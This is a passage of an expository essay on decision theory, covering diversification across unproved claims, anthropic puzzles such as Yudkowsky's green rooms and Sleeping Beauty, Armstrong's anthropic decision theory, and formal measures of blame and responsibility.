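The operator can reduce the spread without giving up programs altogether. Suppose she has several programs, each of which works if and only if a different unproved claim is true. She has a credence of 0.9 in each claim and regards the claims as independent. She divides the stations equally among the programs.

| | Standard deviation | All 100 work | At least 80 work | At least one works |
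|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim (Plan L) | 30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two claims | 21 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Ten claims | 9.5 | 0.35 | 0.93 | almost 1 |
| Plan I | 3 | 0.00003 | 0.999 | almost 1 |

The average is 90 working stations in every row. A second claim makes total failure ten times less likely, but it also makes a total of at least 80 less likely, because the failure of either program disables 50 stations. If the city needs 80, she should use either many claims or just one. If each station can hold two programs and switch to whichever works, she does better on every measure. Every station works unless both claims are false, so the average rises to 99, although the extra equipment may cost more than it is worth.

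Two claims that look different may still be true or false together. Two encryption methods might depend on the difficulty of different mathematical problems, yet the discovery of a fast way to solve such problems could break both. If the operator's credence in the second claim would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 if she learned that the first was false, the chance that both programs fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, rather than the 1% it would be if the claims were independent. If her credence would fall to 0, the second program gives her no protection. Before dividing the stations, she should ask how much her confidence in one claim would change if the other were refuted.

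Someone who wants survivors in at least some branches could diversify more cheaply by letting a quantum coin choose between the two programs and installing the chosen program at every station. If the two claims are independent, the chance that the network fails in every branch is only 1%, but anyone who depends on one particular network still faces a 10% chance of having no water.

One practical advantage of Plan L is that it is easy to test. If the program's failures show up at once, the operator can install it at a single station and learn whether it will work at the other 99. This test is as useful to her as a proof or refutation of C. Under Plan I, she would learn nothing about the other stations from testing one.

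## Choosing once for many copies: how much of the result each should count as its own

The operator of the pumping stations makes one choice for all 100 sites. Suppose instead that each station has its own operator, with the same training and information as the others but no way to contact them. They will presumably all choose the same plan. Each operator could therefore credit her choice with the result at all 100 stations, or with only a hundredth of it. Both methods rank Plan L and Plan I in the same order, because dividing both values by 100 doesn't change which is larger. The rankings can differ when the number of people choosing depends on the unsettled fact.

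### Green rooms and red rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky published a dilemma of this kind in 2009. An experimenter uses a distant binary digit of pi as a logical coin, puts an agent to sleep and makes 20 copies of her. If the digit is 1, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. Each copy cares equally about all 20. The experimenter offers the copies in green rooms a deal, which goes through only if all of them accept. If they do, every copy in a green room gains $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3.

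| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Green rooms | 18 copies gain $1 each | 2 copies gain $1 each |
| Red rooms | 2 copies lose $3 each | 18 copies lose $3 each |
| Total | +$12 | −$52 |

Before she goes to sleep, the agent gives heads a credence of ½. A policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so she wants her copies to refuse.

A copy then wakes in a green room. Since 18 of the 20 copies see green on heads and only 2 on tails, Bayes' rule gives

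$$Cr(\text{heads given green})=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9.$$

Accepting now seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60, so she accepts. The other copies in green rooms reason the same way, and the deal goes through.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that the copy was counting the gains of the other green copies twice. But the conflict remains even if the agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, and the deal makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Accepting is then worth an expected −1 paperclip beforehand, and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 to a copy in a green room.

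Yudkowsky argued from this that agents would not want their later selves to treat the colour of the room as evidence. A UDT agent doesn't treat it as evidence. It judges the policy "accept if the room is green" by its original credence of ½, and so refuses. Ignoring the colour is less demanding than ignoring a proof, which the general argument for updatelessness about logic requires, because the copies haven't computed the digit. If they could compute it, they would accept on heads and refuse on tails. That policy is worth 0.5 × $12 = $6 in advance, so the earlier agent would approve of it too. The colour of the room can't help the copies in this way, because some of them see green however the coin lands.

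Yudkowsky was uneasy about giving up this kind of reasoning altogether. Some theories of cosmology imply that chance collisions of particles will produce vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, momentary minds with false memories of an ordinary life. He worried that an agent who never reasons from her own situation could not reject the idea that she is one of them. One reply is that a UDT agent doesn't need to decide whether she is one, because she chooses for every place where her procedure runs, and nearly all the good she can do is in places where she is not a Boltzmann brain.

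### The same dilemma without copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh found a version of the dilemma without copying. Twenty people meet and discuss their strategy. A logical coin has already selected one of two buckets. If it came up heads, the selected bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, and if tails, it holds 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble, looks at it privately and keeps it. The experimenter then offers everyone with a green marble the same deal as before.

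Someone who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. This is an ordinary inference from a sample, with no uncertainty about which copy she is. Yet the group should agree in advance to refuse, since accepting loses $20 on average. Yudkowsky accepted that the two problems were equivalent. The conflict therefore doesn't come from copying, consciousness or indexical uncertainty.

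It comes from how the deal combines people's answers. The first row of the table below shows the original rule. In the second, the experimenter picks one of the 20 people at random and, if her marble is green, lets her decide for everyone. In the third, each person with a green marble decides whether to make her own bet, which wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails.

| Who decides | Value of accepting, in advance | Value to someone with a green marble |
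|---|---|---|
| All green holders, about one deal | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| One person picked at random | +$2.80 | +$5.60 |
| Each green holder, about her own bet | +$6 | +$0.60 |

Under the second and third rules, a person who acts on her 90% probability of heads does what the group would want. A randomly picked person is nine times as likely to get the decision on heads as on tails, and the group makes nine times as many separate bets on heads. Under the original rule, there is one deal however the coin lands, but 18 people consider it on heads and only 2 on tails. If each of them counts the whole result as her own, they count the $12 gain eighteen times and the $52 loss only twice.

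### Dividing the result among those who decide

This diagnosis supports a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made to Yudkowsky in conversation. A copy in a green room can keep her credence of 90%, but she should take only a share of the responsibility for the result. She is one of 18 deciders on heads and one of 2 on tails, so accepting is worth

$$0.9\times\frac{12}{18}-0.1\times\frac{52}{2}=0.6-2.6=-\$2,$$

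and she refuses.

The agreement with the advance view is not a coincidence. Write $P(w)$ for the original probability of case $w$, $V_w$ for the total result in that case, and $n_w$ for the number of deciders. Seeing green raises a copy's credence in a case in proportion to the number of deciders it contains, so her new credence is $P(w)n_w/N$, where $N$ is the expected number of deciders. When she divides each result by $n_w$, the number of deciders cancels:

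$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,n_w}{N}\cdot\frac{V_w}{n_w}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_w P(w)\,V_w.$$

Here $N$ is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 2 = 10, and −$2 is a tenth of −$20. Dividing the result undoes the update's effect on the decision, and the copy doesn't have to disbelieve anything.

Yudkowsky's first reaction to the proposal was distaste. A later critic objected that decision theory is about achieving one's goals, not about avoiding blame, and that an agent could justify almost any choice if she could freely rescale her payoffs. Supporters can reply with the case of ten people who must vote unanimously for a policy that benefits them all. If they are certain to vote alike, it makes no practical difference whether every vote is necessary or each vote brings about a tenth of the policy, so dividing the result looks less like an evasion. The calculation is justified because it ranks the options as the group would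 have ranked them in advance, though the critic is right that the word "responsibility" doesn't justify it.

The agent also has to divide by the right number. In another example from the same critic, two coin tosses determine whether a machine creates three copies of a person, one each in Rooms 1, 2 and 3, or only one copy, in a random room. Three copies have a ¼ chance of being created. A sign in each room truthfully names one room the copy is not in, picked at random from the other two. Each copy chooses coupon A or coupon B for her favourite charity, and the charity gets nothing unless they all choose the same coupon. Coupon A pays $12 if there are three copies and nothing if there is one. Coupon B pays $6 if there are three and $2.40 if there is one.

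In advance, A is worth $3 and B is worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2.40 = $3.30, so B is better. Suppose a copy, once she exists, gives the three-copy case a credence of ½ because it contains three of the people she might be. If she divides the result in that case by three, A is worth $2 and B is worth $2.20, so she correctly chooses B.

She might instead share the result only with copies whose sign matches hers. If there are three copies, half the time one other sign matches hers and half the time none does, so her average share is ¾. A is then worth 0.5 × 12 × ¾ = $4.50 and B is worth 0.5 × 6 × ¾ + 0.5 × 2.40 = $3.45, and she wrongly chooses A. All three choices produce the result, so she should divide by three, even though their signs differ.

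### Two ways to count possible observers

Psy-Kosh's players agree on the 90% credence because there are 20 of them whichever way the coin lands. When the coin also determines how many people exist, philosophers disagree about the credences themselves. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) examines the simplest case, a variant of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms on tails. If someone finds that the machine has created her, what credence should she have in tails?

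Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she gives each possible world its ordinary probability and reasons as if she were a random observer within that world. Both worlds were certain to contain an observer, so her credence in tails stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were chosen at random from all observers who might exist, which favours worlds with more observers like herself. There are three such observers, one on heads and two on tails, and each is equally probable, so her credence in tails is 2/3.

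Suppose everyone the machine creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The copies will all make the same choice, and each cares about their total profit. If a coupon costs $x$ pounds, buying yields a total profit of $2(1-x)$ on tails and $-x$ on heads. The highest price a copy will pay depends on her credence in tails and on how much of that total she counts as the result of her own choice.

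| | Total responsibility | Divided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| SIA (credence in tails 2/3) | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| SSA (credence in tails 1/2) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

For example, under SIA with total responsibility, the coupon is worth buying when 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) exceeds 1/3 × *x*, which is true for prices below 80 pence. Someone who chose a policy before the toss would compare ½ × 2(1 − *x*) with ½ × *x*, and would want the copies to pay at most 2/3 of a pound. Two of the four combinations give that price. A person who pays up to 80 pence has counted the second copy twice, once in her credence and once in her payoff. If she stops at 50 pence, she hasn't counted the second copy at all.

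An onlooker therefore can't work out a copy's credence from what she buys. Citing an earlier report, *Anthropics* (2012), Armstrong points out that agents who use SIA and SSA can always make the same decisions while calculating different probabilities. What a copy will pay also depends on whether she uses CDT or EDT. A CDT copy counts only the profit on her own coupon, which on tails is half the total, while an EDT copy counts the profit on both coupons. So CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA both give a price of 2/3.

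Combining SSA with total responsibility does not always lead to the right choice, because the result also depends on SSA's reference class, the set of observers from which a person imagines that she is a random draw. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, if the reference class is all 20 copies, SSA gives a copy who sees green a credence of 90%, just as SIA does, and with total responsibility she wrongly accepts. If the reference class contains only copies in green rooms, her credence stays at 50% and she refuses. That narrower reference class would be hard to defend in the case of Psy-Kosh's marbles.

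### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) leaves the disputed credences out of the decision. An agent who follows ADT uses only the ordinary probabilities of the coin, her own preferences, and how her choice is linked to other agents' choices. Armstrong presents the theory as a version of UDT and FDT for problems about one's place in the world.

For identical copies, the theory follows from three principles, though not every problem needs all of them. First, an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Second, how a problem came about doesn't matter. If a machine has just created the copies, they should choose as they would if an earlier self had been there to commit them. Third, agents should choose alike in any two problems with the same possible combinations of linked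 choices and the same payoffs. A CDT agent could object that the third principle assumes EDT without saying so. Armstrong replies that even a CDT agent would want other people, and her own future copies, to follow it.

Under ADT, the price of the coupon depends on what the copies care about.

| What each copy cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause, such as making paperclips | 2/3 |
| The total welfare of the copies | 2/3 |
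| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 |
| Only herself, as a particular body | 2/3 |
| Only herself, as a particular mind | 1/2 |

The two selfish copies differ in how they think about a world with only one person in it. The machine can create two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads it creates just one of them, chosen at random. If Sleeping Beauty identifies with her body, a heads world that contains only Snow White doesn't matter to her. She compares a ½ chance of gaining 1 − *x* with a ¼ chance of losing *x*, and pays up to 2/3. If she identifies with her mind, she counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person is psychologically identical to her. Her chance of losing *x* is then ½, so she pays at most ½.

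A copy who cares about average welfare must also decide whose welfare to include. If she includes eight other people who exist either way, buying raises the average by 2(1 − *x*)/10 if the coin lands tails and lowers it by *x*/9 if it lands heads. The most she will pay is then 9/14 of a pound, or about 64 pence, and this approaches 2/3 of a pound as she includes more people. Armstrong compares this to the way SSA gives different credences for different reference classes.

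ADT makes Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher somewhat less strange. Physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion times as many. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them not to bother, and offers to bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion. Under ADT, a philosopher who values only his own winnings bets at even odds. A philosopher who values everyone's total winnings accepts the extreme odds, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion people would win the same bet. His choice is no stranger than other cases in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision.

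But the physicists wanted to know which universe they live in, and they can't learn that from ADT. One objection to Armstrong is that a credence is also a person's expectation of what she will see, which is meaningful even if nobody offers her a bet. In Psy-Kosh's game the objection is plainly right, since someone who draws a green marble should expect to see mostly green ones if the others open their hands. Armstrong doubts that such expectations are well defined when people can be duplicated or lose their memories, because human intuitions about identity didn't evolve to handle those cases.

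ADT can also apply to agents who are not identical. Armstrong calls a restriction on the agents' possible joint choices a linking. A linking is self-confirming if believing it makes the agents choose in a way that makes it true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, if both believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If both believe they will choose differently, each expects 3 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so both defect and the belief is false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and maximises expected utility given that linking.

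Suppose each coupon buyer has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon enough to value it at 5 pence extra. Both buyers will accept a price below 2/3 of a pound and refuse one more than 5 pence above it, so the linking "we will choose alike" is self-confirming at those prices. At prices in between, the linking fails, because a buyer who assumed it would decide by her own taste, and the other buyer's taste might be different. Agents who differ may also disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating. Armstrong assumes they have some agreed method for this, and the theory is incomplete without one.

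### When CDT can follow the best advance policy

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines a way for a CDT agent to follow the policy that looks best in advance, by changing her beliefs about where she is. CDT might otherwise seem unable to follow that policy, because it tells an agent to ignore choices that hers doesn't cause.

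In Newcomb's problem, the demon might predict the agent's choice by simulating her, in which case she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, taking only one box causes the demon to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With a credence of ½ in each, taking one box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, even by CDT's standards.

Cooper and colleagues also consider a demon that is right only 75% of the time. The agent can model it as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads and simulating her on tails. As in the coupon example, there is one decision on heads and two on tails. Under SIA, her credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, and by CDT's calculation taking one box is better by about $332,667. In advance, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth $251,000. The difference,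 $499,000, is 1.5 times the CDT figure because the expected number of decisions is 1.5.

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that if every linked decision belongs to an exact copy of the agent, and the agent uses SIA, the best advance policy always passes CDT's test. A policy passes if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to change her action at any single point. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors, twins and anything else whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They describe this dependence with a function from the agent's action probabilities to the other party's.

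If the function is differentiable, meaning that small changes in her policy have roughly proportional effects on the other party, she can assign a suitable credence to being that party. This credence is larger the more sharply the other party's behaviour responds to hers. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with this credence, a policy passes CDT's test exactly when no slight shift towards any action would raise its expected value, as calculated in advance. The best policy must meet this condition, since otherwise a slight shift would improve it.

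Other policies can meet the condition too. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and done the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. This policy passes CDT's test, but so does always defecting, which is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 also passes, although it is her worst possible policy, worth only about 1.68.

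The same thing happens in the green rooms. Suppose each copy there accepts with probability *p*. The deal needs 18 acceptances on heads and 2 on tails, so the policy's expected value before the coin flip is 6*p*¹⁸ − 26*p*² dollars.

| Probability of accepting | Value in advance | Why no copy would change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the deal fails whatever she says |
| about 0.955 | −$21.09 | accepting and refusing are worth the same to her |
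| 1 | −$20 | refusing would give up an expected $5.60 |

The $5.60 figure therefore measures only what a copy expects to lose if she alone refuses while all the others accept. A CDT copy who is sure that the others will accept is right to join them, given what she cares about, and if every copy reasons this way, the deal goes through. So CDT with SIA permits the copies to refuse but doesn't require it. To find the best of the three policies, they still have to compare whole policies, as the agent did before going to sleep.

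The result also doesn't cover a predictor that reacts abruptly, for example by treating certainty quite differently from a probability of 99.9%. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem of this kind in which the best advance policy fails CDT's test under every reasonable theory of where the agent is. A reasonable theory, in their sense, assigns some credence to the agent being any exact copy who might exist, includes the effect of her action on what that copy does, and assigns no credence to situations that can't arise. They also assume that once the policies are fixed, each party randomises independently every time it acts.

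### Updating on one's location under EDT

An EDT agent who uses SIA takes total responsibility for the result and pays up to 80 pence for the coupon. A bookmaker can exploit such an agent in the original Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and wipes her memory between awakenings. The evening before the experiment, the bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, he offers her another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

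The first bet is worth 0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 14 = $1.50 to her. When she wakes, her credence in tails is 2/3, and she knows that on tails she will take the second bet twice. The second bet therefore seems to be worth 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67, so she takes it. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12, so she loses $2 either way.

The same agent can go wrong about a mathematical claim. Suppose 100 copies each have a calculator that gives the right answer 99% of the time, and each starts with a credence of ½ in a claim X. A copy whose calculator reports that X is true should be 99% confident of it. If each copy makes her own bet and cares about the group's total, each should be willing to risk up to $99 to win $1. But a copy who uses EDT also reasons that about 99 copies will win this bet if X is true and only one will lose it if X is false. She multiplies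 her 99-to-1 odds on X by this 99-to-1 ratio of copies, and so is willing to risk up to $9,801 to win $1.

Some philosophers and decision theorists conclude that an EDT agent shouldn't update on her location. One defender of updating replies that these losses don't show that her beliefs are wrong. If Beauty can bind herself the evening before, she will foresee the trap and commit to refusing the later bet. If she can't, she chooses with the beliefs she has on waking, and her earlier self's interests give her no reason to choose otherwise. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended a similar view, on which a person's selves at different times are like different people, who can each act reasonably and still end up with a result that is bad for all of them.

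The defender also argues that it would be odd for a person's beliefs about a coin to depend on her theory of choice. Someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct would, for that reason alone, be unsure how to respond to the evidence. She might also have to believe different things depending on whether she was selfish. And not updating doesn't always protect an EDT agent from a Dutch book. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has constructed one that works because the agent's awakenings differ in an irrelevant detail while her choices remain linked.

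A critic argues that combining SIA with EDT counts the second awakening twice, because SIA raises the credence in tails to allow for it and EDT doubles the payoff to allow for it again. The critic says an agent should make only one of these adjustments, and compares making both to following two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works alone, but following both adds the red twice. The defender answers that SIA is a theory of belief and EDT is a theory of choice, so they are not two ways of doing the same thing.

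Psy-Kosh's game suggests that the defender is right about belief. The players should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, whatever theory of choice they hold. But that doesn't mean they should accept the deal. The defender also thinks they should refuse if they can agree on a binding strategy beforehand. The disagreement is about copies who never had that chance because they were created after the experimenter set up the rooms. Under Armstrong's principle that a problem's history doesn't matter, they should refuse too. The defender would let them accept, because no earlier self had a reason to want them to refuse.

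## Credit and blame when everything succeeds or fails together

Suppose the operator had a credence of 0.9 in C and installed Plan L, and somebody then refuted C. All 100 stations are dry, and an inquiry must decide how far she is to blame. Her choice was reasonable, since at the time she expected an average of 90 working stations from either plan. But Plan I would almost certainly have kept most of the stations running.

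### Blame for one station and for all of them

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blame, between 0 and 1, for a particular bad outcome. They start with how much more probable the agent's act $a$ made the outcome $\varphi$ than some alternative $a'$ would have:

$$\delta=\max\bigl(0,\ P(\varphi\text{ given }a)-P(\varphi\text{ given }a')\bigr).$$

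The probabilities date from before the act, and "given" has the causal meaning it has in CDT. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

$$\text{blame}=\delta\cdot\frac{N-\max\bigl(c(a')-c(a),\,0\bigr)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an act to the agent, which can include danger, time and mental effort, and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger $N$ is, the less a given cost reduces blame. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blame is the highest value calculated for any of them. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to live if Bob did this and certain to die if he did nothing, so δ is 1, but the cost to Bob is so high that his blame can be close to 0.

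An alternative matters to an agent's blame for an outcome only if it would have made that outcome less likely. Suppose six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If he leaves it alone, he has no blame for the five deaths. His blame for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever would have required no sacrifice from him.

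Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't discuss any case like the pumping stations, but their formula is easy to apply here. We assume that the two plans cost the operator the same.

| Outcome | Probability under Plan L | Probability under Plan I | Blame for choosing L | Blame for choosing I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station 17 fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every station fails | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 0.1 | 0 |
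| At least one station fails | 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0 | about 0.9 |

Her blame for the failure of each of the 100 stations is 0, but her blame for all of them failing is about 0.1. Blame for a shared failure is therefore not the sum of the blame for its parts. The city as a whole can complain that she left it without a backup, but no village can complain that she put its own supply at greater risk, because Plan L made no station less reliable.

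She would have borne some blame under Plan I too, for making it almost certain that some village would go dry. So a positive figure doesn't prove that an agent chose badly. To judge whether she did, the inquiry has to weigh the possible outcomes against one another, as expected utility does.

### Responsibility once the facts are known

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish blame from responsibility, which they assess with all the facts known. They count the smallest number *k* of other things that would have to change before the result depended on a given person's act. Her degree of responsibility is then

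$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) contrasts this with a 6–5 vote, in which *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The figures add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) suggests that 1/2ᵏ sometimes fits people's intuitions better, which would give each voter 1/32 in the 11–0 vote.

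The operator's responsibility for the total failure is 1, because Plan I would have prevented it. A villager at station 17 would probably have water now if the operator had chosen Plan I.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the responsibility she should have expected to bear, given her credences before she acted. They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

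On this definition, the operator's blame for the total failure is again about 0.1, but her blame for station 17 is about 0.09 instead of 0. Before she chose, there was a 0.1 chance that C was false, and in that case separate parts would have kept station 17 running with probability 0.9, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives 0 because it also counts the equal chance that Plan L would save station 17 from a breakdown under Plan I.

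Their figure seems the better guide to whether the villager has grounds to complain about the choice, since the operator couldn't have made her supply safer by choosing differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives an agent had, both of which seem necessary for moral judgment.

### Voters who can't differ

To get 1/6, we have to imagine five voters switching while another doesn't. If all eleven voters run the same procedure on the same information, this can't happen, because the vote can only be 11–0 or 0–11.

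Chockler and Halpern describe a refined definition of cause that allows only reasonable changes when testing whether one event depended on another. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Billy's aim is perfect, it may be wrong to test what caused the bottle to break by imagining that Suzy didn't throw and Billy threw but missed.

They don't apply the refinement to voters who must agree. If we do, and allow only unanimous votes, no vote can change while the other ten stay the same. No single vote is then a cause of the result, so each voter's responsibility drops from 1/6 to 0. But if we also include the procedure's output in the model, changing it changes all eleven votes together, so the output has a responsibility of 1.

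*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives another case in which responsibility depends on which changes we allow. Suppose one voter controls a block of 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If the first voter could have split her block evenly, that one change would have made the single vote decisive, so the second voter's responsibility is 1/2. If she couldn't have split it, the single vote could not have been decisive, and the second voter's responsibility is 0.

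A voter's decision theory determines whether she can count the procedure's output as her own act. A CDT voter sees herself as choosing one vote, while an FDT voter sees herself as choosing the output and could accept a responsibility of 1. All eleven voters could do so without contradiction, since responsibilities needn't add up to 1. A court dividing the damages among them would need another rule. The rule that copies use to divide a result before choosing wouldn't necessarily work, because it is meant to rank their options correctly.

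If someone wrote the procedure, then under any of these theories she is responsible for its output, because she could have written a different one. The same is true of the operator who installed one program at 100 stations.

Blame is less clear if each station has its own operator, all 100 choose Plan L, and the city needs 80 working stations. Suppose each operator was justifiably sure that the other 99 would choose Plan L whatever she did. She couldn't have brought the number of working stations up to 80 by switching to separate parts, so her blame for the shortage is 0. But if we treat all the operators as one agent, that agent's choice of Plan L raised the probability of a shortage from about 0.001 to 0.1, so its blame is about 0.1.

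Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same gap among fishermen who exhaust a shared stock. A fisherman who expects nearly all the others to overfish has very little blame for the collapse, because holding back would hardly have helped. Yet the fishermen as a group have blame close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure could help divide the group's blame, but leave this to further research.

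If separate parts would have worked wherever anybody used them, that measure gives each of the 100 operators a responsibility of 1/80, because 79 others would have had to switch before her choice decided whether the city had enough water. This again assumes that the operators can switch one at a time. If they can't because they all run one procedure, an FDT operator can ask what would have happened had the procedure chosen Plan I, and her own blame is then about 0.1, the same as the group's. Fishermen are rarely that much alike, so this doesn't help much with their case.

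### Failing to work something out

The inquiry might say that the operator should have known C was false. A logically omniscient agent would have been certain that Plan L would fail at every station. If we judge the operator by that agent's credences, her blame is 1. By the same standard, anyone who causes harm by relying on a false mathematical claim also has a blame of 1, however long mathematicians take to refute the claim.

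However, judging agents by their own credences can be too lenient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the literature he had received, which warned of dire effects on patients with a certain heart condition. When such a patient dies, they judge the doctor by the credence he would have had if he had read the literature.

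A doctor can read a warning in a few minutes, but refuting C may have required years of work and a new idea. The operator has a good excuse if no search within her means had much chance of success. But she may not have needed to refute C. If the program's failures show up at once, she could have found them with a trial at a single station, and the difficulty of the mathematics would not excuse skipping it.

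Suppose no such trial was possible, but she could have paid to settle C before choosing, and settling it was worth nine stations to her. She should have paid if the cost was equivalent to five stations, but not if it was equivalent to twelve. Failing to work something out therefore seems culpable when the benefit she should have expected from doing so exceeded the cost.

There are two ways to calculate how much blame she has for not paying the five stations. The first treats her like the doctor and uses the credence she would have had after the search. That credence is 0, so her blame for the total failure is 1. The second treats "settle C, then choose" as an alternative act with a cost. Judged from beforehand, this act would have lowered the probability of total failure from 0.1 to almost 0. If $N$ is worth 20 stations, her blame relative to it is 0.1 × 15/20 = 0.075. If settling C had cost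 15 stations, the figure would be 0.025. (Her overall blame is still 0.1, because she could also have avoided total failure by choosing Plan I at no extra cost.)

The first method makes blame depend on what the search would have found. Suppose two doctors never read the literature on the drugs they prescribe, and only one drug's literature contains a warning. The doctors are equally lazy, but under the first method only the one who missed a warning is to blame. Under the second, both are to blame for the risk they took. But the second method requires a probability that unread literature contains a warning. A careless doctor may think this negligible, so we would still have to say what probability he should have given it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the judge to use whichever probabilities seem most appropriate, so their formula is compatible with either method.

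*The responsibility of bounded agents*, an undated abstract, proposes to look for a moral code that varies with an agent's computational architecture, but does not offer one. Such a code could apply both to artificial agents and to people with impaired control over their own thinking. One of the abstract's starting points is bounded optimality, under which the operator would be blameless if the best program that a mind like hers could run would also have installed Plan L.

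This seems right, but it would need an exception for agents who cause their own limitations. The driver may be unable to judge the risk properly after several beers, but he could have judged it before he started drinking. Similarly, an operator who puts off looking for a refutation until the night before her deadline can't excuse herself by saying she had no time.

### Luck when the result could not have been different

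Suppose an operator in another city installed a program that works only if a different claim, D, is true. She had equally good evidence, had a credence of 0.9 in D, and made the same checks, but D was true and all her stations are running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula treats the two operators alike because it uses only probabilities from before the act. Most people would probably judge the first operator more harshly.

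Philosophers call this resultant moral luck, which is luck in how an act turns out that affects how we judge the person who did it. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the subject prominent in the 1970s. Many people find it unfair to judge someone by something she couldn't control. But it would also be odd if the first operator felt no worse than the second, or thought she owed her city nothing more.

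We can accept both reactions if we separate the quality of a choice from what the agent must put right afterwards. The two operators chose equally well, but only the first caused a failure that she must explain and help to repair. Chockler and Halpern's measures of responsibility and blame fit this distinction. The operators have the same degree of blame, but the first operator's responsibility for a total failure is 1 and the second's is 0, since no such failure occurred in the second case.

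An inquiry also has a practical reason to take notice of the result, since it can't observe how carefully the operator thought. Suppose it believes that half of all operators are careful, and rely on claims that are true 90% of the time, while the other half are careless, and rely on claims that are true only 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an operator is careless after her claim proves false is

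$$\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 0.83.$$

If her claim proves true, the probability is about 0.36. So when an operator fails, the inquiry can be more suspicious of her without blaming her for the result itself.

But the 100 dry stations still count as a single miss. If the inquiry treated them as 100 independent failures, it would multiply the odds that she was careless by 0.5/0.1 = 5 for every station and become practically certain that she was.

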